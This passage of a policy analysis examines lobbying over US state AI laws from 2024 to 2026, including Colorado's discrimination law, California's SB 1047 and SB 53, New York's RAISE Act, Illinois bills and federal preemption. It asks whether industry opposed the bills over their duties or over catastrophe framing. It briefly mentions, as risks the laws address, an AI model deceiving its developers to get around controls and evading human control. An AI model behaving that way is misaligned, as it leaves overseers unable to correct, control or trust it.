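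More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to shape SB 4, according to an Axios analysis of state records that Simon quotes. Bzdek (2025), in *The big winner of the special session?*, attributed all 150 to the technology industry and pointed out that they outnumbered the state's 100 legislators. But the early registrations in FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) include organisations outside that industry, such as mortgage lenders, an airline, an association of towns and cities, and two supporters of SB 4, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the AFL-CIO. Most clients wanted amendments, and none had registered as opposed.

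Even a company that strongly opposed the 2024 law had reason to help shape SB 4, which might have reduced the company's obligations. The 150 lobbyists are good evidence that many organisations cared about the law, but they don't reliably show how many opposed it.

One of the clients was the American Innovators Network, the group backed by Andreessen Horowitz that was also campaigning against New York's RAISE Act that summer. It may have fought RAISE, a frontier safety bill, harder, since it was advertising against that bill but wanted to amend Colorado's. Still, it was evidently willing to pay for lobbying on an AI bill that had nothing to do with catastrophe.

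By Sunday, August 24, the sponsors thought they had a deal. Rodriguez had dropped a requirement that deployers tell people the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced a decision against them. Then he introduced an amendment making developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, which would generally let an injured person recover the full damages from either one. He also removed provisions that would have shielded companies in some circumstances.

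The deal collapsed overnight. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports that technology executives warned AI development would move to other states, none of which had such a rule. BSA said the deal "fell short", Kiowa County Press reported. Titone said technology companies "do not want any liability".

Rodriguez blamed only the technology industry. In a speech quoted in the Pagosa Daily Post's *Colorado Special Session Sends First Set of Bills to Governor* (2025), he said that consumer groups, educators, unions and business had all accepted the compromise. But Loren Furman, the head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, objected that the liability rule would have meant "higher legal risks for all businesses".

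Rodriguez rewrote SB 4 so that it only moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The House passed it 48 to 14. Nearly all the votes against it came from Democrats, some of whom thought the technology lobby was bullying the legislature.

Simon considered this a defeat for industry, which had won a four-month delay but no change to the law's substance. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) correctly predicted that the delay would give companies another legislative session to weaken the law or have it repealed.

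### The lawsuit and the replacement

Polis convened a working group that autumn to draft changes. By April 2026, businesses were demanding limits on disclosure and liability, according to Axios' *Colorado's 2026 legislative session enters its final bruising weeks* (2026).

On April 9, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to stop the law, and two weeks later the US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had told the department to challenge state AI laws. The department's objections were also unrelated to doomers. It argued that the required disclosures were compelled speech, that companies would have to take race and sex into account to avoid discriminatory results, and that compliance was too burdensome, according to *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), a guide from the law firm McDermott.

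On April 27, a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general. Under the agreement, the state would not enforce the law, or any replacement passed that session, until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

Legislators introduced SB 26-189 four days later, and Polis signed it on May 14. The new law repealed the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, along with the requirements for risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). People still have a right to know when software has materially influenced a decision, to correct wrong data and to ask for human review. The law requires that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable",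 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The new law also resolved the dispute that had made the 2025 deal fail. In discrimination cases, courts are to divide liability between developers and deployers according to fault. Developers are generally not liable if a customer uses a system in a way the developer didn't intend. Companies have 60 days to correct most violations before the attorney general can act, a grace period that expires in 2030. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

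The lawsuit probably pressured legislators, but it can't explain the whole retreat. Rodriguez had been offering to soften the law since June 2024, and the working group began months before xAI sued. Some of the law's supporters also accepted the result. The ACLU of Colorado and a disability rights group testified for SB 26-189 (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), and Rodriguez defended it as protecting consumers without being "onerous" (Axios, *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules*, 2026).

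Opponents therefore won most of what they wanted by arguing about cost and liability, even though the law's main sponsor was the Senate majority leader. They had unusual help from the governor, who had publicly supported congressional Republicans' attempt to suspend state AI regulation for ten years. Business groups also did well in the 2026 session on issues other than AI. Axios (2026) reported that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce said it had defeated 13 of the 15 bills it opposed, and that business leaders had defeated or weakened tougher labour rules.

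### Large developers and local employers

The largest technology companies and the local organisations faced different risks. Developers mainly feared having to pay for discrimination by their customers. They had a similar complaint about SB 1047, which might have made them liable for harm that other people did with their models. Their rejection of the August 2025 deal is the part of the Colorado dispute most relevant to frontier safety bills.

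Local organisations talked more about the cost of using the software. Groups representing school boards and school executives said they couldn't afford to comply by February 2026. An official at the Boulder Chamber said that businesses were pausing expansions and considering leaving the state. The leader of another business chamber told Colorado Politics (2025) that small firms could not afford the rules, and that the state was regulating a technology it did not yet understand.

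Hospitals were among the most active. AdventHealth, a hospital company, appears seven times in the 2024 lobbying register, more often than Google or Microsoft. SB 26-189 largely exempts health-care providers covered by federal medical privacy law. Organisations such as hospitals and school districts don't train frontier models, so a bill like SB 1047 would not have required them to write safety plans. Their opposition shows how a costly law can attract opponents, but it is little evidence of how Google or OpenAI would have treated SB 1047 if its backers had never mentioned extinction.

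### A public safety bill in the same state

In 2025, Colorado legislators also considered a bill with closer links to the AI safety movement. Encode, the Secure AI Project, the ACLU and several unions supported HB25-1212, titled Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence. Fewer than 30 lobbying clients registered on the bill, but several business groups among them took a stronger stance against it than they had taken on the discrimination bill. The table compares the 2024 registrations with those in Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill* (2025).

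| Client | SB 24-205 (discrimination), 2024 | HB25-1212 (public safety), 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Amending | Monitoring |
| Amazon | Amending or monitoring | Monitoring |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Opposing | Monitoring |
| Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce | Opposing | Opposing |
| Colorado Chamber of Commerce | Amending | Opposing |
| Colorado Technology Association | Amending | Opposing |
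| Colorado Bankers Association | Amending | Opposing |
| Comcast | Amending | Opposing |
| United Airlines | Amending | Opposing |
| Colorado AFL-CIO | Opposing, then amending, then monitoring | Supporting |

Five of these clients moved from seeking amendments to outright opposition, as we would expect if the safety groups' involvement made business more hostile. But Google and Amazon, which build advanced models themselves, only monitored the public safety bill. So did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the local chamber in Westminster, which had both opposed the discrimination bill.

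The registrations don't give reasons, and there are other explanations for the difference. Many technology companies first opposed SB 24-205, then switched to seeking amendments, perhaps because they expected the majority leader's bill to pass. They may have thought HB25-1212 was weak enough to stop altogether. By 2025 they were also trying to undo one Colorado AI law and had reason not to want another. The House postponed its debate on HB25-1212 until May 9, after the session had ended, and the bill died.

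Companies strongly opposed SB 24-205 even though nobody had presented it as protection against catastrophe, so industry opposition to a state AI law doesn't depend on that framing. The framing may still have made a difference to other bills, and the registrations on HB25-1212 leave open that possibility.

### Opposition before ChatGPT

Industry lobbyists were also resisting rules on algorithms before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and before the 2023 pause letter made stopping AI a public demand. Oduro cites California's Automated Decision Systems Accountability Act of 2021 and the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 as examples. The California bill concerned checks on automated systems that government agencies wanted to buy. According to Oduro, business and technology groups warned that such measures would stifle innovation, and later repeated the warning against SB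 1047, the RAISE Act and Colorado's law.

This is thin evidence about the earlier bills. Oduro works for Data & Society, a research institute that favours stronger regulation, and does not name the groups that lobbied against the 2021 bill or detail their objections. Either bill might also have failed for reasons unrelated to lobbying. But if Oduro's account is right, industry was already using its standard argument against AI regulation at least a year before anyone could have taken an argument against state bills from the pause campaign.

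## Frontier safety bills whose terms changed while their backers stayed

Colorado's law shows that companies will fight a costly AI bill that has nothing to do with catastrophe. Between 2024 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois considered several bills that were all about catastrophe but had different requirements, with overlapping groups of supporters. If companies objected to the requirements, their opposition should have eased as the requirements did, whereas if they objected to doomers, weaker terms should have made little difference, because many of the same people still backed the bills.

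### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed, required developers to take precautions before they trained a model. A developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut down the training and every copy under its control, and write a safety plan clear enough for an outsider to check. It then had to test whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable damage. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training and testing.

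From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed a yearly statement about the remaining risks. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who might be training such a model, and be able to cut them off. Wiener had dropped his original proposal for a separate regulator, but the bill would still have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to which models the law covered.

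The liability provisions were the harshest. Trade groups had attacked the fines of up to 10% and 30% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. These fines applied to violations that hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a newly trained model, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages. Developers could not use contracts to pass their liability on to customers.

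SB 53 has almost none of this. Besides its rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers, it requires developers to publish a report with each new model, according to the state Senate's floor analysis. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can fine them for breaking their own framework, but they decide what to promise in it. The state's technology department may recommend changes to the law's definitions but cannot make them.

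The table compares the two California bills with the later ones in New York and Illinois.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as first passed | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
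| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of that cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| State can seek damages for harm | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Test for the full set of duties | Model cost over $100 million to train | Revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |

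Wiener told reporters much the same thing, calling SB 1047 "more of a liability-focused bill" and SB 53 "more focused on transparency" (NBC News, *Anthropic backs California bill that would mandate AI transparency measures*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that legislators in New York and Michigan had moved in the same direction, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

### Who accepted the weaker California bill

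The backers changed much less than the terms. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced SB 1047's third sponsor, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. But the Senate's list of SB 53's supporters still included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Existential Risk Observatory and the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter. A company that opposed SB 1047 because of its backers therefore had nearly as much reason to oppose SB 53.

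Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 (Anthropic 2025). In 2024 it had asked for amendments to SB 1047 and then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not endorse the bill. It explained the difference by contrasting SB 53's disclosure rules with SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates." It also pointed out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic already published some kind of safety framework, so SB 53 would mostly require them to keep doing so.

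Anthropic's support is weak evidence about whether "doomer" framing drove industry opposition, though. The company has warned about catastrophic risks since its founding, so it was unlikely to reject a bill for mentioning them. Its change of position shows that the terms mattered to a developer that already accepted the framing.

OpenAI is a better test. It opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that frontier safety should be left to the federal government. The San Francisco Public Press described Anthropic as the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With 'Reverse Federalism' Strategy* reported that OpenAI ultimately endorsed the law. OpenAI could evidently accept a law supported by the publisher of the pause letter if it required little that the company wasn't already doing. However, endorsing a law that has already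 passed concedes little, and OpenAI soon used this one as a model for other states.

The trade associations CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 53, as they had SB 1047. They are among the eight opponents named in the Senate analysis, which lists no AI developers as opponents. Developers may still have objected to the bill and left it to their associations to oppose it. The list is also incomplete, because it omits Chamber of Progress even though the analysis quotes that association's letter against the bill at length.

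Chamber of Progress again complained about speculation, calling the evasion of human control a "highly abstract" risk and saying developers would have to plan for unrealistic kinds of misuse. It also complained about vague definitions, the burden on startups and the exposure of business secrets. Part of its letter concerned an earlier draft, because it criticised a $100 million threshold that legislators later replaced. But it had made similar complaints about SB 1047, and it still objected when the duties were much weaker.

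CalChamber's continued opposition would fit the doomer account if the association was still reacting to the bill's subject. But it also kept opposing the discrimination bill AB 1018 after the author narrowed it. Trade associations may oppose most state AI bills that impose any duties, in which case their continued opposition is weak evidence for either account. The developers changed their positions after the liability, the shutdown requirement and the ban on unsafe releases were removed.

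### Three versions of the RAISE Act

New York's bill became weaker twice, once before the legislature passed it and once after. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, closely resembled SB 1047. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, required a yearly outside audit, protected whistleblowers and stopped developers from shifting liability to customers by contract. The maximum penalty was 5% of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, rising to 15% for later violations.

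Legislators had removed the audit, the whistleblower protections and the rule on contracts by the time they passed the bill in June. MultiState reported that Bores thought state labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section. The New York State Senate's final text also replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. It limited when a developer could be blamed for someone else's misuse of its model to cases where the developer's actions were a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was foreseeable, and reasonable precautions could have prevented it.

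These concessions did not prevent the advertising campaign that began later that month. The bill still banned unsafe releases and had much larger penalties than SB 53 would have, so opponents had plenty left to object to.

The text that New York legislators passed in June contains no audit requirement, so Hochul's amendment cannot have removed one. Some later accounts get this wrong. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), for example, says that New York passed an audit requirement and dropped it after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. Industry may still have been responsible for the requirement's removal before the bill passed.

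Hochul's opening offer in those negotiations was a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and for a while neither side would move. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her complaint was about the bill's duties, much like the complaints in industry's letters.

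The agreed replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest company that could be fined for these violations, with just over $500 million in annual revenue, would pay at most about 0.2% of a year's revenue for its first. The replacement also dropped the ban on releasing unsafe models, which had covered a developer's own use of a dangerous model as well. Under the new text, developers instead submit summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

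The amended law also narrowed incident reporting. The June version required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if the theft clearly raised the risk of a disaster. The amended law requires a report only if the theft, or a loss of control over a model, results in death or injury. The one kind of incident that developers must still report before anyone is hurt is a model deceiving them to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

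Gounardes and Bores won some additions to California's rules. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and developers must describe "in detail" how they handle risks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules and charge large developers for its costs. But the San Francisco Public Press calculated that the provisions taken from SB 53 were about 95% the same as California's wording.

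The amendment reduced the bill's duties but kept the language about catastrophe. The June text had no statement of purpose, while the amended law has one that mentions concern that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". The amended law also adds a model's evasion of human control to the dangers that define such a risk, and lowers the threshold from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Much of this wording came from California, so the drafters may not have chosen it for its own sake. Still, if industry and Hochul had objected mainly to the catastrophe framing, the rewrite was an easy opportunity to tone it down.

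OpenAI approved of the result. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, listed New York's law among those building a common baseline for the country (Lehane, 2026). But Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president helped to fund, continued its campaign against Bores after the bill was softened.

### Illinois and the limits of liability

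In Illinois, a company supported a bill that referred to mass casualties and reduced developers' liability for them. SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability if a frontier model caused death or serious injury to at least 100 people or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). This included cases where someone used the model to make a biological or nuclear weapon. Developers would have lost the protection if they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. They would also have had to publish a safety plan, but the bill included no way to enforce it.

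OpenAI testified for SB 3444. According to Quartz (2026), its spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they focused on reducing serious harm while letting people use the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on stricter liability bills, told Munis that OpenAI's approach was "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

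Anthropic preferred SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and to report incidents. It would also have made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Both bills concerned mass-casualty risks, but they differed on developers' liability, and the two companies took opposite sides.

In May 2026, after widespread criticism, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support SB 3444's liability protection. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces the testimony, in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said the company had testified for the bill because it would help align state and national standards. She said some people had mistaken OpenAI's silence on liability for approval. The company's earlier statement had not mentioned liability, but liability protection was the bill's most prominent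 feature, and a company that disliked it could have said so in April.

SB 3444 shows that OpenAI would accept a bill full of catastrophe language if the terms suited it. But the AI safety groups were backing SB 315 instead, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated the same terms if they had come from people it considered doomers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported that bill, the narrower successor to SB 3261, and Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project helped shape it. Its main addition to the California and New York rules is a yearly audit. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and must report each way the developer has fallen short (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the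 first time.

NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315 over its audit requirement, arguing that no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards yet existed. TechNet's Ninia Linero told a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" (quoted in Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). CalChamber had raised a similar objection to the audits in AB 1018.

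| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed | Opposed | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Endorsed eventually | Backed, then disowned its limits on liability | Endorsed |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed | – | Opposed |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Opposed | Opposed | – | Opposed |
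| TechNet | Opposed | Opposed | – | Objected to audits |

A dash means that no position is on record here.

### Why developers would accept an audit

OpenAI supported SB 315 more readily than SB 53, although SB 315 was stricter, which suggests that companies don't simply prefer fewer duties. Even Nathan Calvin of Encode said he was pleasantly surprised, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*.

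This is partly because the audit demands less than its name suggests. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate or the model is safe. Wisor pointed out that a company could do everything it promised and still release something dangerous. The NYU Stern Center noted that some companies' frameworks are too vague for anyone to audit properly. SB 1047's auditor would have checked compliance with a much stricter rule, the duty to take reasonable care against mass-casualty harms, and the attorney general could have used the published findings in a lawsuit for damages.

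OpenAI also wanted something in return. By the spring of 2026, the industry's push for a favourable federal law had stalled, and Lehane was promoting a fallback he called "reverse federalism". Large states would pass nearly identical laws, which would become a national standard in practice and later a model for Congress. In his July article, Lehane said states should copy the provisions on safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warned that further additions would cause "policy creep" and a confusing patchwork, and thought states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to the federal government.

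To avoid many different laws, companies may therefore have found it reasonable to accept an audit that other states could copy. The audit would also have been a small burden compared with SB 1047's requirements. This fits the business-interest account, in which companies want a single rule as well as low costs. A company that wants a single rule might accept a somewhat stricter law in Illinois to discourage a much stricter one elsewhere.

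### Who is exempt and who gains

The test for which companies a law covers also affects competition. Suppose a startup has spent $200 million on training frontier models and has $50 million in annual revenue. The RAISE Act as first passed would have imposed the full set of duties on it because of its spending on computing power. Under the amended law, it has too little revenue to count as a large developer. It must still publish a short report about each model and report serious incidents, but the penalties for breaking those rules apply only to large developers.

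The amendment also exempted companies that train a smaller model to imitate a frontier one, a method known as distillation. The June version had covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power. Route Fifty noted that the revenue test also benefits foreign developers, such as Chinese companies with relatively low revenue.

These changes did little to help OpenAI or Google, which the law covers either way. If anything, they leave smaller rivals with fewer obligations. They helped venture capital firms much more, because those firms invest in companies that spend heavily long before they earn much. Gounardes said the pressure during the negotiations came from venture capitalists. That fits their financial interests, but it doesn't prove that they asked for the revenue test, which was already in SB 53.

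Andreessen Horowitz had complained about this kind of burden in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an article on its website. The article argued that proposals in states including California and New York would raise compliance costs even for small developers with no ties to those states. It also argued that the Constitution leaves regulation of the national AI market to Congress, an objection that exempting startups would not address.

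Leading developers had different reasons to support a disclosure law. Anthropic wrote that without one, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A legal duty to disclose stops rivals from gaining an advantage by cutting back. The duty adds little burden for a company that already publishes a framework, and more for one that would rather not publish one. A law that exempts companies with low revenue is a poor way to keep out newcomers, which supporters of smaller companies often suspect large ones of using regulation to do. It is better suited to holding the largest competitors to the same rules.

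Trade associations speak for members with different interests. One member may already follow a rule that another would find expensive, and a third may not build AI models but fear that legislators will extend the rule later. Opposing a bill is then the safest common position. The Insights Association, which represents market researchers, and the Los Angeles County Business Federation both opposed SB 53, although few of their members could ever have trained a frontier model. This explanation is an inference from who the members are, since the associations did not give it themselves. But it accounts for the split over SB 315 more easily than the doomer explanation does, because if the backers' views were the problem, OpenAI had as much reason as TechNet not to support the bill.

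### What else changed between 2024 and 2026

The duties were not the only thing that changed after SB 1047, so some of the companies' new tolerance may have other causes.

Legislators and their staff presented the two bills differently. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies that mentioned human extinction. The Senate's 2025 analysis of SB 53 relied on Wiener's more restrained references to hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. But different staff wrote the two analyses, and Wiener did not talk only about extinction in 2024. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* quoted him calling SB 1047 a "commonsense measure" that would put companies' existing commitments into law.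 He argued much the same for SB 53.

A change of tone probably does not explain OpenAI's change of position, because its chief executive signed the extinction statement in 2023, a year before the company opposed SB 1047.

The working group that Newsom convened after his veto probably mattered more. Wiener modelled SB 53 on the group's June 2025 report. Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, was one of its three leaders. Companies and legislators could now support a frontier safety bill on the authority of Newsom's experts, whatever they thought of the Center for AI Safety. If a change in framing reduced the opposition, this is the most plausible way it happened.

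But despite the experts' authority, legislators did not adopt everything they recommended. Their report also favoured independent assessment of risks, MultiState noted, but legislators removed outside audits from SB 53 to meet opponents' objections. The parts that survived were those large developers found easy to accept. The report also named loss of control as a danger, but Chamber of Progress still dismissed that risk as abstract.

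By 2026, the risks were also harder to call hypothetical. Daniel Didech, SB 315's sponsor in the Illinois House, cited a mass shooting that he described as inspired by AI and an attack on a municipal water utility that used AI systems. He also alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too capable at cyberattacks to release to the public. Didech added that governments had not banned cars or electricity. Voters favoured regulation too. The San Francisco Public Press cited polls in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act. Opposing a safety bill put a company's reputation at greater risk than it had in 2024, as OpenAI discovered with SB 3444.

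Public pressure could explain why OpenAI endorsed some safety law, but not why it chose those particular terms. Nor does it explain what happened in New York in 2025. The RAISE Act as first passed is the closest example of a bill with SB 1047's duties but without its history. It banned unsafe releases and set large penalties, but it had different authors, no shutdown requirement and strong public support. It was awaiting Hochul's decision when Newsom signed SB 53. Both bills carried some of the "doomer" framing, and Gounardes had spoken of catastrophic risks to humanity when discussing RAISE. Yet Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that same autumn, while industry groups were paying for advertisements against RAISE. Hochul's later rewrite removed the ban and most of the penalties but kept the bill's focus on catastrophic risks.

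## Federal pressure against state AI laws of every kind

OpenAI accepted stricter rules in Illinois partly because it hoped other states would copy them and create a single standard. Companies had already sought a single standard more directly by asking the federal government to override state laws. If opponents of state AI bills mainly wanted to stop states from regulating AI at all, we would expect them to have attacked laws about discrimination, deepfakes and children as readily as laws about catastrophe.

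### What companies asked for in 2025

In early 2025, the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan, and several companies asked it to preempt state AI laws. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* quotes their submissions. OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" national framework to replace state laws. Meta wanted to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda". Google asked for one national framework for frontier models, and Andreessen Horowitz asked for a law preempting state restrictions on developing models. TechNet suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Microsoft and Anthropic didn't mention preemption.

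Google, Andreessen Horowitz and TechNet thus concentrated on the kind of law most closely tied to catastrophe framing. We would expect this if doomers had provoked them, but these are also the laws that apply most directly to companies that build or invest in advanced models.

Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill, which the House passed by one vote in May. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 200 state laws that the moratorium would probably override. Forty state attorneys general warned that these included laws against sexually explicit deepfakes, discriminatory rent-setting software and automated phone scams. The moratorium's supporters offered to shorten it to five years and exempt some child-safety laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

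An industry lobbyist told Obsolete that the moratorium came from Andreessen Horowitz. The lobbyist said the largest companies all wanted it but avoided asking for it as bluntly because they feared looking greedy. The Financial Times reported that a lobbyist for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was promoting it, although Microsoft had not requested preemption in its written comments. Companies may therefore have wanted more than they asked for in public. But a political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents described the loss of the deepfake laws as an unintended consequence, so companies could have supported the moratorium without objecting to every law it would have removed.

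SB 1047 may have helped start this campaign. Obsolete calls it a likely "major inspiration" for preemption, and traces the idea of a moratorium to an article that Adam Thierer wrote for the R Street Institute in May 2024, while California legislators were considering the bill. If so, the state bill best known for its links to doomers contributed to opposition to state AI laws in general. But companies may have sought preemption because of the bill's liability rules rather than those links. The consultant also said the moratorium began as a coordinated effort by companies that faced AI bills in several states.

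### The December 2025 executive order

By August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Congressional Republicans tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill that autumn. When a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked in November, MultiState (2025) suspected the White House meant it as leverage for that attempt. The attempt failed, and Trump signed an order on December 11.

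In the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose some of their remaining federal broadband money. He also asked for a proposed federal law that would override conflicting state laws except in some areas, including child safety.

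The order names only one state law, Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, which was unrelated to warnings of catastrophe. Trump objected that the law might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He also complained that 50 sets of rules would burden start-ups and that some states were regulating beyond their borders. He didn't mention doomers or catastrophic risk.

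The order could still reach frontier safety laws. It directed the Commerce Department to look for laws that unconstitutionally required developers to disclose information, and disclosure is the main requirement of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. Axios expected those two laws to be among the first targets (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026).

The Justice Department set up its task force on January 9, 2026, and later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), and had still not published its list in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The list would have been the best guide to which kinds of law the administration most wanted to stop. S&P Global reported that two House Republicans, one from Colorado and one from New York,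 had asked the department to include both Colorado's law and the RAISE Act.

### How Utah's HB 286 died

The administration's first known attempt to stop a particular state bill targeted HB 286 in Utah, a strongly Republican state. Rep. Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican, modelled the bill on SB 53 but also required child protection plans and protected whistleblowers more broadly, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. On January 27, 2026, a committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) approved it 8 to 0, with two members not voting.

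White House officials then urged Fiefia in several conversations to drop the bill. A source told Axios that the officials suggested no changes that would make it acceptable, and that one said nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him. On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the majority leader of the Utah Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which Axios' *Scoop* first reported. The office called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, but did not say why.

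Days later, the majority leader of the Utah House moved to "circle" the bill, or postpone debate on it. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* reported that the House never took a final vote. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group, told Axios that the memo had caused "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".

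Cabrera (2026) reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* that state leaders also gave reasons of their own. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concern about states telling the federal government what to do on national security. Republican leaders also worried that regulating how companies develop AI would drive them to countries with weaker laws, but Fiefia had told the committee that his bill would not regulate development.

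A second bill by Fiefia, on companion chatbots that simulate friendship or romance, kept advancing. It was more specific than HB 286, and would have required companies to remind minors every hour that they weren't talking to a human and to keep chatbots from promoting suicide, self-harm or sexual behaviour to them. The administration had reason to fight this bill too if it wanted to stop every state AI bill, or even if it cared only about how much a bill prescribed, since HB 286 was arguably the milder of the two.

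The administration evidently distinguished between regulating frontier developers and regulating chatbots. Hostility to catastrophe framing could explain this, but so could a wish to protect the leading AI companies or the promise in Trump's order to leave child-safety laws to the states. HB 286 also had a child protection section, but the White House did not offer to let Fiefia keep it.

### The charge about safety-movement donors

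Some critics of HB 286 objected to its backers. The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket* says a network of left-wing activists connected to effective altruism was behind the bill and was using children to bring California's rules into Republican states. Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Fiefia, who introduced the bill five days later. The Secure AI Project commissioned favourable polls and hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House as a lobbyist. Its chief executive had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the Center for AI Safety.

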